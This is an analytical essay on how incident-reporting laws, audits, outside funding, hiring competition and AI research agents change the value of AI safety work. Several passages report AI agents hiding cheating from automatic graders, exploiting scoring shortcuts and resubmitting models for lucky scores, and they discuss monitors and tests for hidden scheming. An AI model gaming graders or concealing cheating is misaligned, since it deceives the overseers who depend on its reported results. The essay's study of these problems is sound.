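Legal duties to report incidents lower the value of one kind of AI safety work and raise the value of another. Suppose a law raises the chance that a company reports an incident it has noticed from 40% to 80%. A campaigner who persuades companies to report makes a difference only when they would otherwise have kept quiet. Those cases fall from 60% to 20% of noticed incidents, so an hour of her work is a third as valuable as before. An hour a researcher spends helping companies notice more incidents becomes twice as valuable, because each extra incident is twice as likely to be reported to the authorities.

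Detection matters because reporting deadlines start when a company finds out about an incident. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July 2026, so a report under that rule would have been due on 25 July. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that time.

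The American definitions of an incident are also narrow. SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* use the same four categories. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model's deception counts if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

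The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and wasn't on the scale of a catastrophe, so deception is probably the only category that could have covered it. The agents tried to hide their cheating from automatic graders, but lawyers could disagree about whether that counts. Redrafting the definition so that it plainly covers such a case would do more good than campaigning for a shorter deadline.

The reporting rules reduce the value of campaigning for public disclosure less than they appear to, because the incident reports go to officials. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and Illinois exempts some of the information too. The public gets an annual report with anonymised totals, which California has to produce from January 2027. EU signatories have to include an analysis of the causes in their reports and send a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident. Misalignment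 researchers would very much like to read those reports.

### Audits

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains any deviations, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

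A compliance audit substitutes for the work of outsiders who compare a company's published promises with its public behaviour, since an auditor with the internal files can do that better. It complements work on the promises themselves. If a company would keep half its commitments without an audit and 90% with one, the audit makes getting a good commitment into its framework 1.8 times as valuable. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, not the safety of the models, so a company with an undemanding framework and perfect records would pass.

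*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives some idea of what to expect. It reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large industrial plants already had to pay for environmental audits and chose their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were instead assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent teams measured some of the emissions again to check the auditors' work.

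Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. After a change in who chose and paid them, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Plants under both systems had been paying for audits, so the spending alone had achieved very little.

Illinois lets each developer hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. It does require the auditor to have expertise in frontier model safety, and an AI auditor may have more of a reputation to lose. The harder problem is verification. The researchers in Gujarat could catch a false reading by measuring the chimney's emissions again, but nobody has an instrument that detects a model's concealed aims. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its tests and recorded the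 results correctly without knowing whether the model had fooled the tests.

### Copyright policies and release dates

Much regulatory compliance is unrelated to catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires every frontier developer that releases a model to publish its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Only large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which can go in the same document.

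The EU code has the same mixture. According to the European Commission, two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers can meet the transparency duties by filling in a standard form. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists copyright duties that include a written policy, respect for owners who have reserved their rights, safeguards against copying in the model's output, and a contact point for complaints.

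Copyright and documentation work may benefit authors and customers, but its relevance weight for the safety community's problem is zero. If a developer has ten people on this work and two on tests for loss of control, all twelve work on AI Act compliance but only two work on the community's problem.

Even the safety chapter could become mostly a label. The experts who led its drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and the experts cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise it, companies far behind the leaders will assess whether fairly ordinary models could escape human control. Many more people would then be assessing loss of control, without reducing the risk.

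### What compliance has changed so far

It is early to judge. The Commission gained the power to demand information, examine models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The Commission's December questions about undressing apps did not concern catastrophic risk.

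Requesting information is the mildest of the Commission's powers, but it may help safety research the most. An official who doubts a company's assessment can ask for the evidence behind it, so a company that expects such a request has a reason to run a proper test beforehand.

The major developers had published frameworks before SB 53. The law added deadlines, penalties and a duty to follow those frameworks. OpenAI's training pauses, the most drastic safety measures of 2026, came after an embarrassing break-in, not after an order from a regulator.

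The code has also given outsiders a common standard for rating developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, including three Chinese ones, with the code's wording on outside evaluators. A companion page, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), does the same for the duty to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. One entry records that a developer varied the amount of computing allowed in hacking tests and, in weapons tests, counted a model as successful if any of five attempts succeeded. Raters can now cite a text that companies have accepted instead of having to defend their own idea of good testing, which makes an hour of rating more useful. But the entries record what companies report, so a developer that tests carefully and publishes little could look as bad as one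 that hardly tests.

### Would the rules have come anyway?

In late 2023, an essay widely discussed in the effective altruism movement argued that the safety community should stop assuming that the rest of society would ignore the danger. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, Britain had held an international summit, and prominent scientists had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction, all while AI still had a tiny effect on the economy. The timing suggested that impressive new models had prompted this response more than any campaign had. As AI became more powerful and its failures more visible, governments would probably regulate it more strictly, as they have other frightening technologies.

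If so, the community should care less about whether regulation happens and more about its quality. Legislators often get technology wrong. In 1998 the US Congress made it illegal to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, and critics say this has discouraged research on cryptography and made computer systems less secure. The essay recommended work on well-aimed rules and on parts of the problem that society wouldn't solve by default, such as the slow drift of AI systems' values over many generations. It was sceptical of broad public campaigns.

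It also forecast a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. These might include testing a model in realistic simulations, questioning it after altering its internal settings, or using another model as a lie detector.

The replies disputed almost every step:

- The new policies didn't just happen. People in the safety community had worked hard for them, and some thought the lesson was to do more of the same.
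- The trend might stall or reverse, particularly once companies lobbied against it.
- No one knew how to test for a model that deceives its testers, so no government could require a test that worked.
- Rules might be sensible for company-run systems and leave a huge gap for models that anyone can download.

The evidence from 2023 on who deserves credit for AI regulation was mixed. China had regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI although worries about extinction had little influence there, and the EU had drafted its AI Act before those worries spread. But parts of Biden's executive order seemed to reflect them. One commenter objected that the forecast didn't show what would happen without the community's efforts. The reply was that the community would almost certainly intervene, so there was little point in predicting a world where it didn't.

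That is a fair answer for a forecaster, but someone deciding whether to join the effort needs to know what would happen without it. The reply about credit doesn't settle that question either. Even if the campaigners of 2023 were indispensable, one more could add very little, just as a fourth proofreader adds little after three excellent ones.

Events since then have supported both sides. Regulation did stall and partly reverse, as the sceptics had warned. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration has strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a much stronger bill than its successor, SB 53, which takes a "very light-touch approach", according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025).

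Illinois looks more like the world the essay predicted. SB 315 lay dormant from April 2025 until May 2026, then passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 within about three weeks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Another supporter in the House would not have changed the outcome, but the details were still open. Capitol News Illinois reports that late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and others by clarifying who could be an auditor and what an audit should include. The amendments also delayed the effective date by a year, so work on the details can weaken a law as well as improve it.

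The AI safety community had a part in all of these rules. The sponsors of SB 53 included Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both campaign for AI safety rules, according to the California Senate (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who helped to lead the drafting of the EU code, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe from AI. By the definition used here, much of the work of writing the rules was therefore the community's own, while the work companies now do to comply with them is outside work.

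The essay's advice therefore seems right for some legislatures and wrong for others. Where nearly everyone already votes for a bill, effort should go into its wording. In Washington, where the government prefers a voluntary accord, political support is scarce, and even a well-drafted bill would achieve nothing without it. Campaigning and drafting are complements, so it is usually better to work on whichever is lacking.

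Campaigning for another state to pass the same law is probably the least useful option. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as having the same structure as the other two, with the audit as its most significant addition. A developer that already publishes a framework for California would change very little if a fourth state asked for one, but would change more if that state required something new, such as auditors whom the developer doesn't choose.

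The forecast about deception is still open, with eight years left. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight, but it doesn't require any particular test. The EU code comes closer to requiring one, but it isn't American, and what it can require is limited by the best method available. The reply that nobody knows how to test for deception has held up well, which is a reason to work on the tests more than on the rules.

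The worry about downloadable models also remains valid. The EU code's security duties apply until a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one people can already download. This makes sense for preventing theft, since nobody needs to steal a model when they can download it or a better one. But each time someone releases a more capable model for download, more companies can stop guarding their own, and compliance work has almost no effect on the decision to release. An extra hour of the community's work on rules for such releases has probably lost little of its value.

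## How outside money, hiring and automation change the community's position

The calculations so far hold the community's effort fixed while outside work grows. But a new government programme may persuade some donors that AI safety no longer needs them, and a company may hire researchers away from a charity. Such changes affect both how many hours the community puts in and how much good each hour does. The two can move in opposite directions, since an hour may become more valuable only because other people have left.

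Outside money crowds out the community when it leads donors or researchers to leave, and crowds it in when it draws more of them. Suppose a government starts a $10 million AI safety programme, and donors withdraw $4 million they had been spending on such work. Total spending rises by $6 million, but the donors' money had been going to work that counts in full, so whether the problem gets more useful work depends on the programme's relevance weight.

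| Relevance weight of the programme | Worth of its $10 million | Net change after donors withdraw $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | gain of $6 million |
| 0.4 | $4 million | none |
| 0.2 | $2 million | loss of $2 million |

The programme breaks even when its weight equals the share of its budget that donors withdraw, which is 0.4 here. In the last row, spending has risen but the field has lost work. If the field had $20 million a year before, it now has the equivalent of $18 million, and with logarithmic returns the next dollar does 11% more good than before.

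Donors who count all outside money in full are the most likely to cause this loss, because they will withdraw more than donors who check what the money buys. The loss is smaller if the $4 million goes to another part of AI safety.

### Do donors leave when governments pay?

The simplest economic theory predicts that government grants completely crowd out private donations. If a donor cares only about her own spending and a charity's total budget, and the government taxes her $100 and gives it to the charity, she donates $100 less and the charity's budget stays the same. This prediction quickly fails under more realistic assumptions, according to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* Many people also want to make the gift themselves.

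About two-thirds of the earlier estimates in a meta-analysis, *Government support and charitable donations*, show lower donations where government support is higher. But IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence that government spending crowds out either volunteering or donations. Both could be right, because the two-thirds figure counts negative estimates however small they are.

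Donors who choose causes by neglectedness fit the simple theory better than most people do, because they care about total funding and try not to care whose money it is. They will probably withdraw more than ordinary donors would when outside money arrives. They will also usually give that money to another cause rather than spend it on themselves, so AI safety's loss may benefit other causes.

### What happens to private research when public money arrives

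Economists have studied a similar question for decades: whether companies spend less of their own money on research when governments spend more. David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 33 sets of results in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* Eleven showed net substitution, nine of the 19 for single firms or smaller units but only two of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

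Part of the difference may be real, since a company that gets no public money can still learn from the research of one that does. But a promising new technology attracts both governments and companies, so their spending can rise together without either causing the other. Spending can also rise because pay does. A study by Goolsbee, included in the review, found that American public research spending significantly raised the average pay of scientists and engineers. If pay rises by 5%, companies that spend 5% more on research get no more research than before.

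David and colleagues drew no general conclusion, because the studies covered such different programmes and few had a good way of isolating the programmes' effects. They did say that public money is likely to displace private money when officials who want to show a high success rate choose projects with good commercial prospects, which companies would have paid for anyway. An AI safety programme could make the same mistake by funding fixes for faults that customers already complain about.

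In a later study, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) separated cause from coincidence better by using military research spending, which rises and falls with wars, elections and terrorist attacks and hardly depends on how promising an industry looks. A national increase in this spending affects aerospace much more than textiles, so they could compare industries. Their data covered 26 industries in the wealthy countries of the OECD over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015.

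They found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to spend about 5% to 6% more of their own money on research (an effect called crowding in). In American aerospace, they estimate that $3.0 billion of military research in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of extra private research, or about 64 cents per public dollar. They describe the wider evidence as mixed, and they did not test whether other kinds of public spending would have done better.

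#### How far this carries over to AI safety

These studies measure how much companies spend, not whether the extra research serves the government's purpose. If a public safety programme led an AI company to spend more on research in general, much of the extra money might go into making models more capable, and its relevance weight could be zero or negative. The safety community's donors also aren't looking for profitable projects. A company that learns from public research has a reason to spend more, but a donor who gives because a field is neglected has a reason to leave when other money arrives.

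The conditions that determine whether public money crowds private money in or out do apply to AI safety. Moretti and colleagues expect crowding in when public money covers large fixed costs, when its results help others, or when firms can't borrow. They expect crowding out when the supply of specialists can't grow to meet demand. AI safety meets all of these conditions except perhaps the limit on borrowing. Tools and test environments are expensive to build but cost little to share, and experienced safety researchers are scarce. If Trout is right that companies pay for too little exploratory research, public money spent there probably has little company money to displace.

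So it matters what the money buys. NVIDIA's pledge of computing capacity to British researchers adds something that manufacturers can produce more of, and it doesn't take up researchers' time. Part of the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, and much of the money behind the research organisation Resolution, will presumably go on salaries, and both organisations have to compete for staff. If half of Resolution's planned 40 to 80 staff come from other safety groups, the field grows by 20 to 40 people.

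Higher pay and more jobs should eventually attract newcomers, but this can be slow. A study of the American drug industry covered in the 1999 review found that public basic research stimulated private research after six to eight years. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within three years can't count on a response that slow.

Donors also leave for reasons unrelated to neglect. A commenter in the discussion of Rockwell's (2023) *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* estimated that grants from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, made up perhaps $100 million of the $200 million or more spent on AI safety that year, and expected spending to fall significantly in 2023. A donor who had withdrawn in 2022 because the field looked well funded would have been reacting to money that was about to disappear.

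### Competing for the same researchers

A charity with a fixed budget of $10 million can employ 50 researchers at $200,000 each. If competition from AI companies pushes the going rate to $250,000, it can employ 40. The other ten may well join those companies. If they keep working to prevent catastrophe, they still belong to the safety community as defined here, so the community has lost no members, but it has less say over what those ten work on.

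Moving to a company can raise or lower researchers' safety output, depending on their new jobs. A researcher who used to spend all her time on safety and now spends 60% of it, with the rest going to products, has to get about 1.7 times as much safety work done per hour to make up the difference. She could easily do that, since the company may give her far more computing power and its newest models. She may not if the company puts her on work it would have done without her.

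*Have we already lost?*, an April 2026 essay by a member of the community, argues that this movement has gone very far. According to the essay, Anthropic was probably the largest employer of safety researchers in 2024, weighted by skill, but had less than half of the total, and by 2026 it clearly had more than half. The essay gives no figures, and the weighting makes the claim hard to check with a headcount. If Anthropic employed 200 of the community's researchers and 400 worked elsewhere, it would have most of the talent only if its researchers were on average more than twice as skilled as the others.

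One reader called the claim an exaggeration and pointed to the many other safety organisations. Another thought it false for policy, forecasting and public opinion but quite plausible for technical research. The second view is probably the best, since nearly half the people on the 2025 list of safety organisations did policy, governance or advocacy work.

The essay sees both benefits and dangers in concentrating talent at one company. If the best hope is for a careful company to lead the industry, so that it can use safer methods even when they slow it down, then that company needs the talent. The danger is that Anthropic may be wrong about important questions, let profit or status influence its thinking, or hire more researchers than it can use well. A mistake by a company that employs half the field could waste half the field's work. An hour spent checking Anthropic's conclusions from outside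 has therefore probably become more valuable, especially since the company had to withdraw its first explanation of the Claude incidents.

Outsiders also find that hour harder to use. A reply to the essay points out that many of the interesting or worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, which are often all that outsiders can study. Companies publish late or not at all, so an outsider's discovery may be something a company already knows.

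#### Access to decision-makers

Access to people in power is scarce too. Suppose an official has time for ten meetings a month about AI. If 12 people ask for one, each has an 83% chance of getting it. If the field grows and 60 people ask, the chance falls to 17%, and an hour spent preparing for a meeting is worth a fifth as much. The chance falls less if a larger field leads more officials to make time for the subject.

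Growth may also change who gets into the field. A commenter in Rockwell's discussion was unsure whether competition for attention in AI safety would select for skill, as it tends to among surgeons, or reward something else, as it may among politicians. A good adviser's work would be easier to notice in the first case and harder in the second.

Concentration adds another risk, because officials who distrust one company may refuse to listen to researchers who have nothing to do with it. The April essay complains that the American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a negotiating tactic, and that some officials regard AI safety as a plot by the company to control regulation. Unaffiliated researchers therefore gain more than they used to by showing that they are independent.

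### When AI systems do the research

AI agents are a new kind of substitute, because companies can add thousands of them without hiring anyone. In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine of Anthropic's Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgments, a problem that resembles people supervising a smarter AI system (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

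But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger model, with Anthropic's real training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also looked for shortcuts. In the mathematics test, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without doing the task they had been given.

#### Ten failures, 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, whose first version had the broader and less accurate title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, inventing facts, flattering the user and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five Claude agents spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing training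 methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. Each method was scored on the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance. A method failed if it significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

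The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all seven failures for which humans had also proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic says this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raises it. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents at 85% and people at 20%, but the figure for people is the average of six ideas, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

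Even with those cautions, the difference in cost is large. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour and estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computing power for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time could cost $1,200.

They also tried a setup closer to a company's real work, in which a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours improving an early version of a stronger one. It closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result covers only the same ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasts through extensive further training on other tasks.

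#### Which human tasks lose value

| Task | Evidence | Likely effect on the value of a human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a training method for a failure with good benchmarks | Agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures | Falls sharply |
| Suggesting where the agents should start | Human ideas made no difference in the August study, though giving agents different starting points helped in the spring one | Probably falls |
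| Choosing the failure and building its benchmarks | People did this in both studies | Rises |
| Judging whether a good score means a safer model | Agents cheated in some runs, and the tests were only proxies | Rises, until agents can do it reliably |

The third row matters because agents can only improve what people know how to measure. When agents optimised a method against a single benchmark, it didn't carry over to others. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Failures that are very rare, or that have only just appeared in the newest models, may have no benchmark.

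Checking agents' research is the harder case. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs in the August study, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None supplied a winning method, but the researchers note that the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that research by agents could mislead people even if no agent sabotages it. Training agents to win reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes reviewers tend to miss, as in Wentworth's argument about chatbots. Agents also make errors a person wouldn't, such as giving a test for hidden scheming a file name that tells the model what the test is for.

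They think the hardest judgment is how to combine many results. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they share a flaw because copies of the same AI model designed them all, the figure could be as high as 10%. Someone who wrongly assumes the tests are independent could then underestimate the risk up to a hundredfold, even if each test's 10% miss rate is accurate. More automated research makes this mistake easier, so it also makes time spent looking for shared flaws more valuable.

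That gain may be temporary. Chen and colleagues suggest building tools that predict new failures and turn a few examples of a failure into a test, which would automate part of the third row. Agents could also take over some of the checking. For now, a researcher has more reason to continue with a plan to find out whether the benchmarks for flattery measure the right thing than with a three-year plan to improve training against flattery, because agents will probably do most of the training work.

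Automation also adds to the hours of work available to the community. Anthropic has published the software from the August study, so a small group can run its own agents. The agents in that study improved an early version of a frontier model, which remains inside the company and gives its staff another advantage over everyone else.

### Work that nobody else attempts

Participants in Rockwell's discussion had very different ideas of how much spending it would take for AI safety to no longer be neglected. One expected governments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, as they do on climate change or defence. Another calculated that if AI safety were ten times as important and tractable as preventing biological catastrophes, which got roughly $1 billion a year, the two would be equally neglected once AI safety got $10 billion a year. Both figures are far above any estimate of current spending.

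Carl Shulman doubted that attention would turn into work on the problem. He noted that Covid-19 had drawn attention to pandemics, but Congress had rejected a pandemic prevention plan as a low priority, and engineered pandemics got little more attention than before. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that the rest of the world's effort might still matter and shouldn't be ignored. For example, Covid could have made people more willing to spend money on fighting the next pandemic.

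Shulman answered that people focused on the problem pursue whole categories of work that the wider world isn't trying, with large effects in both biology and AI. He added that this work has its own diminishing returns. He gave no examples, but research on detecting concealed aims is a plausible one.

If he is right, a single total for AI safety combines two areas with separate returns curves, and outsiders add work to only one of them. Suppose a community of 1,000 people splits equally between two equally important areas with logarithmic returns, and companies then add work worth 2,000 community members to the first. The next hour of work in the first area becomes worth 80% less, while the value of the next hour in the second doesn't change. That gives the 500 people in the first area a good reason to move. If they all do, the second area has twice as many people and its next hour is worth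 half as much as before, even though no outsider has worked on it.

A 50% loss is much better than 80%, so moving is still the right choice. The 50% loss also means that researchers in an area companies ignore should watch what their own colleagues do. Research agents could also crowd the area once someone builds a benchmark for it, and building that benchmark may be the most useful thing a researcher there can do.
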